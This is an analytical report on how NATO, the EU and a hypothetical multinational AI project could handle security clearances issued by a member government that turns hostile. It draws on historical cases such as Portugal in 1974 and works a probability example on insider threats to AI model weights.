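Turkey withdrew clearances from officers NATO wanted to keep. A government can also continue issuing clearances after the other members stop trusting it, and those clearances remain formally valid. NATO's personnel directive has no separate procedure for this situation, so a security officer would have to follow the ordinary one.

### The ordinary rules with a hostile clearing state

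Suppose Ruritania, an imaginary country, has belonged to NATO for decades and now has a government that secretly works with Russia. A security officer in Brussels notices that a Ruritanian analyst keeps printing papers that have nothing to do with her job. Paragraph 38 of the directive requires her employer to report the concern to the Ruritanian authority that issued her clearance.

If she is a spy, her controllers now know that somebody has noticed her, and they may learn how from the report. They can order her to stop, call her home, or reply that they investigated and found nothing. Under paragraph 31 they decide whether she keeps her clearance, so that reply would leave it valid. Herman Simm could also have suppressed a report from Brussels, but he would have had to hide it from the rest of the Estonian government.

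The security officer has some discretion. Paragraph 38 sets no deadline, and the directive does not forbid telling the NATO Office of Security or the Belgian security service first. A lawyer could also argue that the duty to report is meant to produce an honest decision about the person, and that a hostile authority can't make one. But the directive is, by its own terms, binding and mandatory. An officer who kept quiet would be breaking it because of a judgement about a member government that the alliance itself had not made. Most officials would want written approval from someone senior before doing that.

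Renewals would give Ruritania information about its honest nationals as well. NATO would send Ruritania each person's new questionnaire and security record, and Ruritania could also ask Belgium to search its files. The directive and the 1997 agreement published on Likumi.lv both require members to cooperate with each other's vetting, and neither makes an exception for a government that the others distrust. Through this procedure, the new regime would learn where a Ruritanian economist who despises it lives, who his relatives are, whether he has debts, and perhaps what the Belgian police know about him. Belgium could answer slowly or say very little, but that would go against the plain meaning of the rules.

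A Secret clearance issued the day before a member government turns hostile could remain valid for ten years. Clearances issued before the turn may still be reliable, because the previous government had every reason to keep spies out when it investigated the holders. NATO's records include the date of each clearance, so it could separate these people from anyone cleared later. However, they may have parents and children living under the new government's police, and the authority that has to weigh that risk would be working for the same government.

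The older certificates would also expire, so within ten years the new government would have decided whether to renew the certificate of every Ruritanian who still needed one. It could refuse the people it disliked and approve the ones it had recruited. For each recruit, NATO would receive the same one-page form as before.

Better checks on staff would not solve the whole problem, because a member government receives NATO papers openly. Ruritania would have a delegation at headquarters and would confirm its diplomats' clearances itself. Any document sent to every delegation would reach Ruritania, however honest the Ruritanians on the international staff might be.

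### No rule for rejecting one member's clearances

No clause in the NATO directive, the 1997 agreement or the European Commission's rules on personnel security lets NATO or the EU reject all the clearances issued by one member.

NATO has to work person by person. Under paragraph 15, the head of each NATO body must evaluate the "continuing eligibility" of its staff. That wording is loose enough for the head of an agency to review the Ruritanian employees one at a time and take each off sensitive work. They would keep their clearances and, at least at first, their contracts. In an emergency this might be the right thing to do. But if every Ruritanian lost access for the same reason, the agency would in effect have imposed a nationality ban that the member states had never agreed to.

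NATO would find it difficult to write a proper rule at that point. It decides by consensus, and Ruritania could object from its seat on the Council or on the Security Committee that approves the directive.

The other members might turn to Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows the parties to a multilateral treaty to agree unanimously to suspend it in their relations with a party that has committed a material breach. Passing allied papers to Moscow would probably count as a material breach, because Article 1 of the 1997 agreement forbids disclosure outside NATO without the originator's consent. But the other members would all need more than a suspicion to act on, and the government with the evidence might have to reveal an agent or an intercepted message to convince them.

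It is much easier to stop sharing information with a distrusted member. Article 5 of the 1997 agreement lets the parties make other agreements about classified information they originate. A few allies can exchange papers among themselves, and a government that fears a leak can withhold a paper from NATO. Neither step requires a vote or a public accusation. But joint planning gets worse when some planners have not seen the intelligence, which harms loyal members outside the smaller group as well as the suspect.

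The Commission is slightly better placed, because it can refuse permanent staff access even if their governments have cleared them. *Personnel Security* also refers to decisions to "withdraw or suspend" an authorisation, and does not expressly limit these to cases where the national authority has changed its mind. The Commission could therefore arguably suspend someone's access on its own judgement. An authorisation lasts at most five years, so the Commission would also be exposed to a bad certificate for less time than NATO would.

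In other respects the Commission has the same difficulty. If it learns that an authorised person poses a risk, it must notify the national authority. It must do so "in accordance with the relevant rules and regulations", which gives its lawyers slightly more room for argument than NATO's have. An authorisation that another EU agency had granted on the basis of Ruritania's assurances would remain valid when the person moved to the Commission, and the Commission could hardly refuse experts lent by the Ruritanian government. A Ruritanian lawyer who lost access solely because of her nationality could appeal, and would have a reasonable complaint of discrimination unless the Commission could show a judge why her government's assurances were worthless.

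Article 7 of the EU treaty allows the other governments to suspend some of a member's rights, including its vote, after a serious and persistent breach of the union's values. It requires unanimity among those governments and does not mention clearances.

### Portugal and nuclear planning

In the autumn of 1974, Portugal's NATO allies had to decide what to do about a member they distrusted. On 25 April that year, officers of the Armed Forces Movement had overthrown the dictatorship that had taken Portugal into NATO as a founding member. Within days, the new authorities promised to respect the country's international commitments. But Communists joined the provisional governments, which could not reassure the other members of an alliance formed against the Soviet Union.

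The allies' doubts grew after the conservative president, General António de Spínola, resigned on 30 September. Prime Minister Vasco Gonçalves, whom the Americans suspected of being a Communist, also took over the defence ministry, and the Communist leader Álvaro Cunhal remained in the cabinet. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, told President Gerald Ford that the crisis had strengthened young officers who were said to want Portugal out of NATO, according to *Um envolvimento de “baixa intensidade”*, a Portuguese academic study of American policy during the revolution.

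Portugal belonged to the Nuclear Planning Group, in which NATO members discuss the possible use of nuclear weapons. A British minister named it as a member in February 1974 (Hansard, 1974). By November it was no longer taking part, and the people involved gave different accounts of why.

The Portuguese study treats the removal as American policy and as the first step in isolating Portugal within the alliance. Revolução e Democracia's *A Revolução Portuguesa no WikiLeaks* (2015), a blog post by a writer who sympathises with the Communists, quotes an American cable of 7 November that suggests the decision was Portugal's own. According to the cable, the new president, Francisco da Costa Gomes, promised to withdraw Portugal from the nuclear programme and related activities until its security system met NATO's standards. That same week Vítor Alves, a minister touring European capitals, told reporters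 that nobody had removed Portugal from the group and that a meeting planned for Rome had only been postponed.

Most likely, the allies pressed Portugal to step aside and Costa Gomes agreed. The blog calls him servile and takes the phrase about security standards to mean that the Communists had to leave the government. It is probably right about the meaning, since Portugal's safes and registries were presumably no worse than under the dictatorship, when the allies had let it attend. Calling the problem technical was still useful, because NATO had no procedure for excluding Portugal and needed its consent. Costa Gomes could agree to improve document security more easily than he could accept a judgement on his own ministers. A later government could also meet that condition.

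He had reasons to be accommodating. In Washington on 18 October, Kissinger had warned him about the Communists and said the United States would try to support a non-Communist government if the elections produced one. In December the Americans announced an aid programme that included 20 million dollars in private loans for housing, and Costa Gomes thanked their ambassador for the "Christmas present". A government that needed American loans was in a weak position to fight for its seat, though the published documents do not describe the money as a reward for giving up nuclear planning.

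It is hard to establish how much else the allies withheld. The "related activities" in the cable presumably covered nuclear papers as well as meetings. Direito (2017) writes in *Relações de Portugal com a NATO entre 1974 e 1976* that many records of the relationship are still confidential and that the Portuguese diplomatic archive never gave him access to its files. The available cables, which are about ministers, meetings and the delegation, contain no sign that NATO dismissed Portuguese members of its own staff or rejected their clearances, but with so many files closed, this is weak evidence that it did neither.

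#### The allies disagree about Portugal

In March 1975 a coup attempt by Spínola's supporters failed, and the government moved further left. Kissinger worried that Portugal would not leave NATO. "What do we do if this kind of government wants to stay in NATO?" he asked Ford on 27 March, in a conversation summarised in the US State Department's *Portugal, 1973–1976*. He thought the United States would probably have to drive the Portuguese out. He did not explain how, and the North Atlantic Treaty has no expulsion clause.

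In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ford tells Prime Minister Gonçalves of his concern that Communist influences in Portugal "will be reflected in NATO itself". Gonçalves replies, "But that does not happen." Checking individual clearances could not have settled the point, because Ford was worried about the government that issued them, which Gonçalves led.

West European governments were less pessimistic. The West German and British governments had told a visiting American official the previous October that the leaders of the Armed Forces Movement were not Communists. In May 1975 James Callaghan, the British foreign secretary, said he disagreed with Kissinger and did not think Portugal was past saving. He wanted Ford to spend time with the Portuguese delegation at the coming NATO summit to strengthen the moderates. Kissinger answered that he could not understand how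 the alliance could have members whose foreign policies lay between Yugoslavia's and Algeria's.

Even if NATO had been able to reject Portuguese clearances, its members might not have agreed to do so. The Americans thought Portugal was turning hostile, while the Europeans thought its government was unstable and could still become either friendly or hostile. The Europeans turned out to be right. Restricting Portugal's access to nuclear information let both sides act without first settling this disagreement.

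The United States also tried to change the Portuguese government it distrusted. Its ambassador, Frank Carlucci, had instructions to stop the Communists' advance and protect NATO, and his aid programme included a project to make the Portuguese armed forces professional again. In April 1975 Ford approved covert support whose details are still secret. According to Unredacted's *The US Military Had a Contingincy Plan to Take Over Portugal* (2010), James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, told Kissinger of a contingency plan to take over the Azores, the Portuguese islands where the United States used the Lajes air base. A Portuguese official who knew all this might have seen the United States as the hostile government. Direito argues that the base also restrained Washington, which did not want to lose it by pushing Portugal out of the alliance.

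Trust in Portugal returned because its politics changed. Moderate officers defeated a left-wing military revolt in November 1975, and the Socialist leader Mário Soares became prime minister after elections in 1976. Direito credits the West European allies with acting as go-betweens and persuading Washington to be less pessimistic. The departure of Gonçalves and his allies removed the original objection, regardless of any work Portugal did on its registries in the meantime.

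### Austria after the raid on its security service

Austria is in the EU but not in NATO. On 28 February 2018, police raided the offices of its domestic intelligence service, the BVT, and the homes of some BVT officials. Prosecutors were investigating alleged misconduct inside the service. The interior minister was Herbert Kickl of the far-right Freedom Party, which had signed a cooperation agreement with Vladimir Putin's party, United Russia, in 2016. A Vienna appeals court later found most of the searches unlawful.

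Other European services were worried because Austrian police had seized data from a service that held their secrets, and because a party with ties to Moscow controlled the ministry above it. Several of them cut back what they shared with Austria. Austria also stopped taking part in the working groups of the Club de Berne, an informal circle of European domestic intelligence services. The club is outside the EU's institutions and has no treaty, so its members could make this change without amending any rules or proving that a particular secret had leaked.

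The BVT also did background checks on Austrians who needed access to classified information. If the foreign services' fears were justified, the files on those people were at risk too, much as Estonian files had been under Simm. Yet nobody publicly moved to stop accepting Austrian clearances in Brussels. The foreign services were protecting their own intelligence, which they could do by sending less of it to Vienna. An intelligence service in London or Berlin had no such control over the EU papers that an Austrian official read at the Commission.

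Kickl lost his post in May 2019, when the governing coalition collapsed over an unrelated scandal. Austria then replaced the BVT with a new service, the DSN, which started work in December 2021. The DSN separated intelligence from police investigations and had tougher checks on its own staff. Replacing the service took much longer than changing the government, which had been enough in Portugal.

### Hungarian approaches to EU staff

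In October 2025 the Hungarian investigative outlet Direkt36 and several European newspapers reported that between 2012 and 2018, under Viktor Orbán's government, Hungary's foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit Hungarians working for the EU. Officers posing as diplomats at Hungary's mission in Brussels approached Commission staff, asked for information, and offered money or help with their careers.

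The Commission announced an internal group to look into the allegations. It did not announce that it would refuse to accept Hungarian clearances or place a general restriction on Hungarian staff. Olivér Várhelyi, the Hungarian commissioner, had headed the mission for part of the period, and said he had not known of any such attempts.

Such a restriction would have been hard to justify. The reports described officials whom the officers had approached, and some had evidently refused, since journalists learned what they had been offered. Removing every Hungarian's access would have punished those who refused and given others a reason to keep quiet about similar offers.

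But the ordinary procedure was not much use either. Suppose that in 2016 a Hungarian translator had told the Commission's security staff that she had refused an approach from a diplomat working for Hungarian intelligence. If the staff had concluded that she posed a risk, the rules would have required them to notify Budapest, the government behind the approach. A favourable assessment from Budapest would have meant little, and an unfavourable one might have been retaliation for her refusal. Her best protection was that the Commission could treat her as a witness and ask Belgium to deal with the diplomat, which would have kept her report outside the clearance system.

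Nobody outside Hungary can say with confidence how many of those approached agreed to help. A later government in Budapest could check the service's files, and giving the names to the Commission would be a good way to regain trust. But that government would have to be willing to expose people who had worked for the Hungarian state at the request of its officers, and the Commission would have to believe that the list was complete.

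### Leaving NATO's information agreement

A member that wants to leave the 1997 information agreement sends written notice to the United States government, which keeps the treaty's official papers and informs the other members. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the United States receives the notice. The North Atlantic Treaty is a separate treaty with the same notice period, and the information agreement has no clause that automatically ends a state's participation when it leaves the alliance.

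During that year, the departing state's clearances would remain valid, and it would still receive renewal requests and reports of suspicions about its nationals. The other members would presumably stop giving it important information on the first day, as the agreement allows, but they would still have to decide what to do about its nationals working in their offices.

Article 9 preserves "obligations already contracted" after a state leaves. Ruritania would therefore have to keep protecting the NATO papers it had received, and NATO would have to keep protecting Ruritania's. This is useful when governments part on good terms, but if Ruritania turned hostile, nobody could check whether it was complying. The agreement contains no duty to return or destroy documents, no inspections after departure and no court to hear a complaint. The remaining members would have to assume that Moscow had the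 papers, and change whatever plans and codes they could.

The vetting files would stay in the Ruritanian capital. Belgium could in principle investigate a Ruritanian who had lived in Brussels for fifteen years, if Belgian law permitted it. But the certificate rule in NATO's staff regulations, which was an obstacle for the purged Turkish officers, might still exclude her unless she took Belgian nationality and gave up her Ruritanian nationality.

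### British staff after Brexit

Brexit is an example of a member state leaving without either side turning hostile. Britain gave notice in March 2017, left on 31 January 2020, and remained under most EU rules until the end of that year. Both sides expected to keep exchanging classified information afterwards, and they had almost four years to settle the status of British staff.

For many of those staff, nationality decided whether they could stay, so no one had to consider their clearances. In the EU General Court's *JF v EUCAP Somalia* (2022), a British employee of an EU mission that helped Somalia police its waters had worked on a series of short contracts, each set to end on what was then the Brexit deadline. The last one expired on the day Britain left. Less than two weeks earlier, on 18 January, the mission had told its British staff that it had already chosen people for their posts.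 The court treated the dispute as contractual. British membership of the EU had been a condition of the job, and the job description excluded people from outside the EU.

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, in Vienna, let its British staff ask for an exception, and would consider their skills, their performance and whether its work would suffer without them. The EU General Court's *YD v FRA* (2023) concerns an accounting officer who had worked there since 2002. The agency refused him an exception on 28 December 2020, three days before the transition ended, after his line manager pointed out that two deputies could do the work. He complained that he had been too ill to put his case, but the court found that he had been given enough opportunity, including an offer to let somebody else speak for him.

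Neither employer relied on doubts about the man's clearance. Permanent officials had more job security, because the Commission had promised in 2018 not to dismiss them merely for losing their EU nationality, unless a conflict of interest or an international obligation required it. The clearance question mattered for these officials because some would stay for decades.

The Commission's rules do not directly address what happens to security authorisations when a country leaves the EU, and nothing in them cancels existing ones. The British government had vetted the officials appointed as British nationals, and the UK left the EU in January 2020. An official who received a five-year authorisation that month could apparently have continued reading EU classified information until January 2025, based on vetting by a government that was no longer in the EU.

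Read literally, the rule would leave no national authority to ask when a British official's clearance came up for renewal, and the Commission would have to move the official to other work. Under a more practical reading, the Commission would keep asking the British authorities, which had the records and had given no cause for distrust. Many British officials in Brussels acquired a second nationality, often Belgian or Irish, but the rule is based on the nationality under which the person was appointed. The Commission would have had to update that nationality before the Belgian or Irish authorities could take over the file.

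Britain was willing in principle to go on vetting its nationals employed by international organizations. The UK government's 2021 guidance covers organizations of every kind. Requests from bodies outside defence go through the Cabinet Office to the Foreign Office, which sends the applicant the forms. The request must fall under an existing security agreement, arrangement or "other understanding" with the body concerned.

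Britain and the EU concluded an agreement of this type in December 2020, alongside their trade deal. It requires each side to protect the classified information it receives from the other and not to pass it on without consent. People need an appropriate clearance to see the more sensitive material. The agreement therefore gave Britain a basis for continuing to deal with the EU on security. But it mainly covers information that one side sends to the other, and a British official working in the Commission was reading the EU's own papers. The clause on non-EU clearances in the draft EU regulation would address such a case more directly.

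All of these repairs depended on goodwill. The UK had to keep answering letters about people who worked for a union it had left, and the EU had to believe the answers. If Ruritania left NATO after helping Russia, its security authority might be just as willing to reply, but NATO could not trust its answers.

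## What a hostile turn would mean for a joint AI project

When NATO papers reach an enemy, the alliance can change the plans and codes described in them. A joint AI project would have no such remedy if somebody stole its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because the thief would have the model and nothing the project did to its own copy would affect the stolen one. A member government that turned hostile would also be better placed than other thieves to steal the weights, because some of its citizens would already work inside the project on clearances it had issued.

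### What the project would have to protect

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists three kinds of valuable data in an AI data centre: model weights, proprietary algorithms and training data. The Foundation expects both hostile states and skilled insiders to target them. A joint project would also have to protect its security plans, because a thief who had them would know where the weights are and who can access them.

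In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, studied how to secure AI model weights and graded defences from Security Level 1, which stops amateurs, to Security Level 5. Much of the work since then has been about Level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, defines this level as security that can withstand "the most capable nation-state actors", including any insiders they control.

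One stolen copy of the weights would give the thief everything the model can do. A single theft of an alliance's documents gives away only part of its secrets, and even Herman Simm, who spied for thirteen years, could betray only a fraction of them.

Ownership is also different. NATO members can withhold their own papers from an ally they distrust, whereas a jointly trained model is built with every member's money, data and research. The other members could exclude a hostile state from the next model, but they could not remove their own contributions from the existing one.

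The loss from a stolen model would shrink over time as the project trained better ones. A thief would also need a lot of specialised chips to make full use of the model, but a government that could afford to join such a project would probably have some.

Training methods are harder to guard than weights because people remember them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) notes that leading AI companies rely on trade secrets more than patents. A researcher who has spent two years learning which experiments failed keeps that knowledge after leaving the project. A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands with centrifuge blueprints, but an AI researcher might not need to take any documents. Some planners even want know-how to spread. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) lists among the benefits of membership that scientists "bring techniques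 back to their home institutions".

Staff who cannot access the weights may still be able to help someone steal them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways around a security system, and a technician with no access to the main copy might know where a forgotten one is. The paper also lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates. All three would be easier for a hostile clearing state than for an outsider, because the state has its citizens' files and decides which of them to clear.

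People who only use the model can also extract sensitive information from it. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that a company's internal model is typically more capable and less restricted than the public version, so an employee could get it to produce technical information that the law forbids sharing with foreigners. The article recommends logging employees' prompts and the model's answers, because a record of opened files would not show what the model had told them.

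### What the published proposals say about vetting

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on the most advanced AI research. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work.) Its security would be among the strictest of any published plan. Scientists would face "strict background checks and lifestyle monitoring", work in separate compartments, sign secrecy agreements enforceable by imprisonment, and promise not to work on similar projects after leaving.

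Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would run the checks, or which country would imprison an offender. They hope the United States and China might both champion the project, but it is hard to imagine either accepting the other's clearances. A promise not to work on similar projects would also do little to restrain a scientist whose own government had called her home to work on one. The paper supports its security measures with an unsourced footnote about clearances at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and about IAEA monitoring of nuclear scientists' finances and personal connections. The IAEA's published conditions of appointment include no such monitoring of its own staff. A related paper, *Taking control* (2023), lists "clearances" among the standards MAGIC should meet, along with an isolated network and closed-off facilities.

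The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published two plans for a European "CERN for AI". The 2024 plan, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, divides the work into an open tier and a secure tier. The secure tier would have rules about which employees can access the model weights, occasional integrity tests and an advanced programme against insider threats. These measures apply to people already hired. *CERN for AI* estimates a staff of 3,000, so even a small member state might supply dozens of employees.

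The think tank's 2025 plan deals more directly with governments that misbehave. Petropoulos and colleagues would let the other members suspend a government's vote, restrict its access to sensitive technology and, in extreme cases, expel it. They don't say what would then happen to the staff that government had cleared. They leave "wide security clearances, increased vetting or more centralisation" until AI becomes dangerous enough to require them, but propose agreeing on the triggers in advance so that the institution doesn't have to make such changes "under tremendous pressure". The same reasoning applies to a hostile turn, but their examples of triggers all concern AI's capabilities rather than a member government's actions.

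They also recommend setting up the institution as an EU body, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders. It would then probably rely on national clearances for classified work, as the EU does. Its British, Swiss and Canadian staff would need the clause on non-EU clearances in the draft EU regulation, or a similar one.

Another group of proposals is modeled on Intelsat, which Western governments founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how members got free access to all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data. If an AI project copied that rule, a member could request the training methods instead of stealing them. One online commenter on the paper thought that keeping the technology from spreading would be "hard, if not impossible" in a multinational project, and that this alone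 might be a reason not to have one.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) takes this danger more seriously, conceding that more participants could make information harder to secure. Under its proposal, nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

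Six of the nine founding countries would have to agree to unlock the model's weights, so one hostile founder could neither unlock them alone nor stop the other eight from doing so. However, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If one government could use them without the others' consent, a hostile member could shut the project down. Forethought designed both measures mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project. The main text and the draft treaty call for very strong information security but do not mention vetting the staff who would work on the model once the founders had unlocked it.

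The 2025 blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues does not mention vetting or clearances. It proposes a partnership of middle-sized AI powers that would "call home" leading researchers from abroad. It discusses at length what foreign governments and cloud companies could do to the partnership, and advises against using computers in non-member countries. It treats the members as trustworthy, apart from a remark that different levels of participation should take national security risks into account.

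*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a company with shareholders around the world instead of a treaty organization. If the company were American, the US government could insist on vetting its technical staff. That would avoid relying on each employee's own government, but everyone would then depend on the host state.

Work on private AI companies is more specific about screening staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of rules for reaching Security Level 5. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants leading AI companies to be able to withstand attacks by the strongest states by 2028 or 2029. The draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. A company would rescreen people at the lowest level every 18 months and those at the highest every 13 months, whereas NATO lets a Top Secret clearance run for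 seven years. The company would also rescreen people when they moved to a more sensitive role or when monitoring turned up something worrying.

The task force calls its five levels the best available private approximation of government clearances. In *Open Questions*, it says it does not know whether private vetting can be good enough for Level 5 or whether governments would have to help. If a company worked with a government, that government's rules on repeat investigations would apply. This is simple enough for an American company working with the US government, but a joint project would have to choose among the rules of several governments, possibly including the hostile one.

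### An invented example: State X and its 120 people

Everything in this example is invented. State X has cleared 120 of the project's staff, and 30 of them have access to the model weights. X's government then turns hostile. An agent here means anyone who would now help X steal the weights, whether from conviction, for money, or out of fear for relatives at home.

Let *p* be the chance that any one person is an agent, and *n* the number of people with access. The chance that one person is loyal is 1 − *p*. If each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's, the chance that all of them are loyal is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives

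chance of at least one agent = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose that one cleared person in a thousand was an agent before the hostile turn. The chance of at least one agent among the 30 was then 1 − 0.999³⁰, or 3%. If the hostile turn raises the share to 5%, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, even though the project employs the same people and their clearances are still valid.

Now suppose that the project rechecks everyone and removes those it flags. Let *d* be the share of agents that the rechecks catch. An agent then stays in place with probability *p*(1 − *d*), so the formula becomes

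chance that at least one agent remains = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

If rechecks catch 40% of agents, the chance that at least one agent remains is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or 60%, still far above the 3% the project started with. To get back to 3%, rechecks would have to catch about 98% of agents. The historical record doesn't show what share real vetting catches, and rechecks would have to be done without honest help from X, which holds the records.

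Rechecks also flag loyal people. Of the 120 staff, an expected 6 are agents, and the rechecks catch 2.4 of them on average. If they also wrongly flag 5% of the 114 loyal staff, that adds 5.7 people, so about eight people fail and roughly 70% of them are loyal. The 112 who pass include an average of 3.6 agents. If only one person in a thousand were an agent, the rechecks would flag about six loyal people and have about a 5% chance of catching an agent.

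At 20 cases a month, rechecking all 120 people would take six months, but the 30 who can access the weights could be rechecked in the first six weeks. Routine rescreening on the SL5 draft's 13-month cycle would be slower, covering only about 14 of those 30 in the first six months unless monitoring gave a reason to recheck someone sooner.

The table shows how the chance of having at least one agent with access changes with the inputs.

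| Share of X's staff who are agents | 30 people, no rechecks | 30 people, rechecks catch 40% | 30 people, rechecks catch 80% | 10 people, no rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 2% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1% | 26% | 17% | 6% | 10% |
| 5% | 79% | 60% | 26% | 40% |
| 10% | 96% | 84% | 45% | 65% |

Cutting the number of people with access from 30 to 10 reduces the chance that at least one of them is an agent more than rechecking all 30 at the 40% rate does. It also needs no investigators and no cooperation from X. But if the share of agents is 5% or more, none of the options in the table brings that chance below a quarter.

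These are the chances that an agent is present. The chance that an agent steals the weights is lower, because the agent still has to get them out of the building, and good controls could stop most attempts.

### Why independence is doubtful

The formula treats each person's loyalty as independent of the others', but the same government would be pressuring all 30 people, with one policy and one intelligence service.

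Suppose there is a 50% chance that X leaves its citizens at the project alone, in which case 0.1% of them are agents, and a 50% chance that it presses them hard, in which case 9.9% are. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one agent is the average of 3% and 96%, which is 49% instead of 79%. The project is more likely to be free of agents than the simple formula suggests, but if it isn't, it probably has several. Finding one agent would therefore be strong evidence that there were more.

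X might also stop after recruiting one person, since it needs only one copy of the weights. Its intelligence service could start with the person who has the largest debts or the most relatives in X, and work down the list until somebody agreed. If this always succeeded, exactly one of the 30 people would be an agent. The average chance of a given person being an agent would be 3.3%, lower than in the main example, but the chance that at least one of them is an agent would be 100%.

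If the 30 have an average 5% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts could be anywhere from 5%, if they always act together, to 100%, if X makes sure that at least one does. So the 79% is only a rough guide, and the table is more useful for comparing responses than for predicting what X would do.

Rechecks also tend to succeed or fail together. If X has prepared all its agents to give the same cover story, investigators will probably see through all of them or none. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they catch every agent and a 60% chance that they catch nobody. If the chance that there was at least one agent before the rechecks is 79%, the chance that one remains afterward is 0.6 × 79%, or 47%. This is lower than the 60% for independent rechecks, but when the rechecks fail, every agent stays in place and has been cleared again.

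### What to do on the first day

The project could leave everyone's access unchanged while it investigates, suspend the people in roles with access to the weights, or suspend everyone X cleared. The table assumes that 5% are agents, that their cases are independent, and that each person waits for a recheck, with 20 rechecks completed a month.

| Choice | Chance that an agent among X's staff still has access that day | Working time lost waiting for rechecks |
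|---|---|---|
| Keep access | 79% | None |
| Suspend the 30 by role | 0%, if the list of 30 is complete | 35 person-months |
| Suspend all 120 | 0% | 420 person-months |

Keeping access makes sense if the evidence against X is weak. A change of government is not always a hostile turn, as Portugal's allies found after 1974, and the project would lose good people if it suspended them after every alarming election. Leaving people in place also lets investigators watch a suspect without warning X. But rechecking just the 30 would take six weeks, and an agent would need to succeed only once in that time.

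Suspending X's staff by role would lose the project about three person-years of work across 30 people, and less if they can do other work in the meantime. That loss is small compared with the value of the model weights. Suspension would be worthwhile even if the project thought only 1% of X's staff were agents, because there would still be a 26% chance that at least one agent had access. NATO made a similar compromise when it kept Portugal out of nuclear planning.

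The list of roles should include the people who grant permissions, run the backups, hold the keys and review the logs, even if their job descriptions don't mention model weights. The project would have to draw up the list in advance and train deputies from other countries. Otherwise, it might suspend the only people who could detect a theft.

Suspending all 120 would protect the project against mistakes in that list. On the same assumptions, four or five of the other 90 would be agents. Suspension would stop all 90 from learning anything new about training methods and security plans, but they would still remember what they already knew. The cost is twelve times as high, and 114 of the 120 would be loyal people whom the project had treated as suspects because of their nationality. Some of them would be its best source of information about X's attempts to recruit staff, if they were still willing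 to talk. Just Security notes that most employees of AI companies never need controlled technical information, which is another reason to suspend by role. A blanket suspension would be easier to defend if the project had poor records of who could reach what, or evidence that X was already recruiting widely.

After the six weeks of rechecks, the project would face the harder decision of how many people should get their access back. About 28 of the 30 would have passed, and restoring access to all of them would mean accepting the 60% chance that an agent was among them. Restoring access to only ten would reduce that chance to 28%. The project would do better to decide how many people it needs near the weights, and find other work for the rest, than to restore access automatically to everyone who passed.

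These choices would help little if X had the weights on its territory. Forethought would place half of the project's data centres outside the United States, in the other founding countries. A government that hosted one could send in the police without needing an agent on the staff. Even a site without a full copy could be a weak point. A draft guide from NIST, the American standards institute, warns that attackers can intercept traffic between data centres that train a model together, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. So on the first day the project would also have to disconnect the sites in X and, if it still could, erase the weights stored there.

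Somebody also needs the authority to give these orders. Forethought's draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes to enforce the project's agreements, and votes depend on equity, of which the United States holds 52%. If the United States turned hostile, the other members could not outvote it, and even against a smaller member they would lose time assembling a majority. A security director who could suspend access at once and explain the decision to the members afterwards would not have to wait for a vote.

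## Whether an international body could run its own vetting service

In the invented example, somebody has to recheck the 120 people whom State X cleared, and the project cannot reasonably ask X to do it. The project could avoid this problem by setting up its own vetting service before any member turned hostile. Its investigators could interview people as well as a government's can, but they would have no police or intelligence files of their own. An international body could therefore take over the decision to clear someone much more easily than it could take over the whole investigation.

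### What a vetting service needs

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes American vetting, which follows much the same steps that NATO's standards require, from questionnaire to adjudication. Computers then keep searching databases for new problems for as long as the person holds a clearance. An international body could do some of this without the clearing state.

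| What vetting needs | Can an international body get it without the clearing state? | What it lacks if that state refuses to help |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Partly, from passports, fingerprints, universities and employers abroad | Proof that the applicant is the person born under that name |
| Criminal records | Only from other countries where the applicant has lived, or from a certificate the applicant brings | Reliable word of convictions and arrests at home |
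| Security service files | No, though other members' services may know something | Suspicions that never led to a charge |
| Financial data | Mostly, because applicants can hand over bank statements and tax returns | Accounts the applicant has not declared |
| Interviews | Yes, with the applicant and with people outside the country | Neighbours, teachers and former colleagues at home |
| Legal authority | Only through a treaty | Power to question witnesses there or prosecute liars |
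| Rechecks | Partly, through new interviews and documents | Alerts about new arrests, debts and contacts at home |
| Adjudicators | Yes, it can hire them | Evidence for them to weigh |
| Appeals | Yes, it can set up a panel | Anything the state withholds from the panel |

Security service files are the hardest part of vetting to replace, though a government can search its own very cheaply. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95% of American background investigations. It charges other US agencies $24 for a check of the FBI's investigation files, $424 for an interview with somebody who knows the applicant, and $1,139 for an in-depth interview with the applicant (DCSA, 2025). An international body could hire retired detectives to do the interviews, but it could not get the FBI's files checked unless the United States agreed.

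A false answer from a government is worse for a vetting service than no answer, because a service that gets no answer at least knows that information is missing. If a hostile state sends a clean police record for one of its own agents, the adjudicators will probably count it in the agent's favour.

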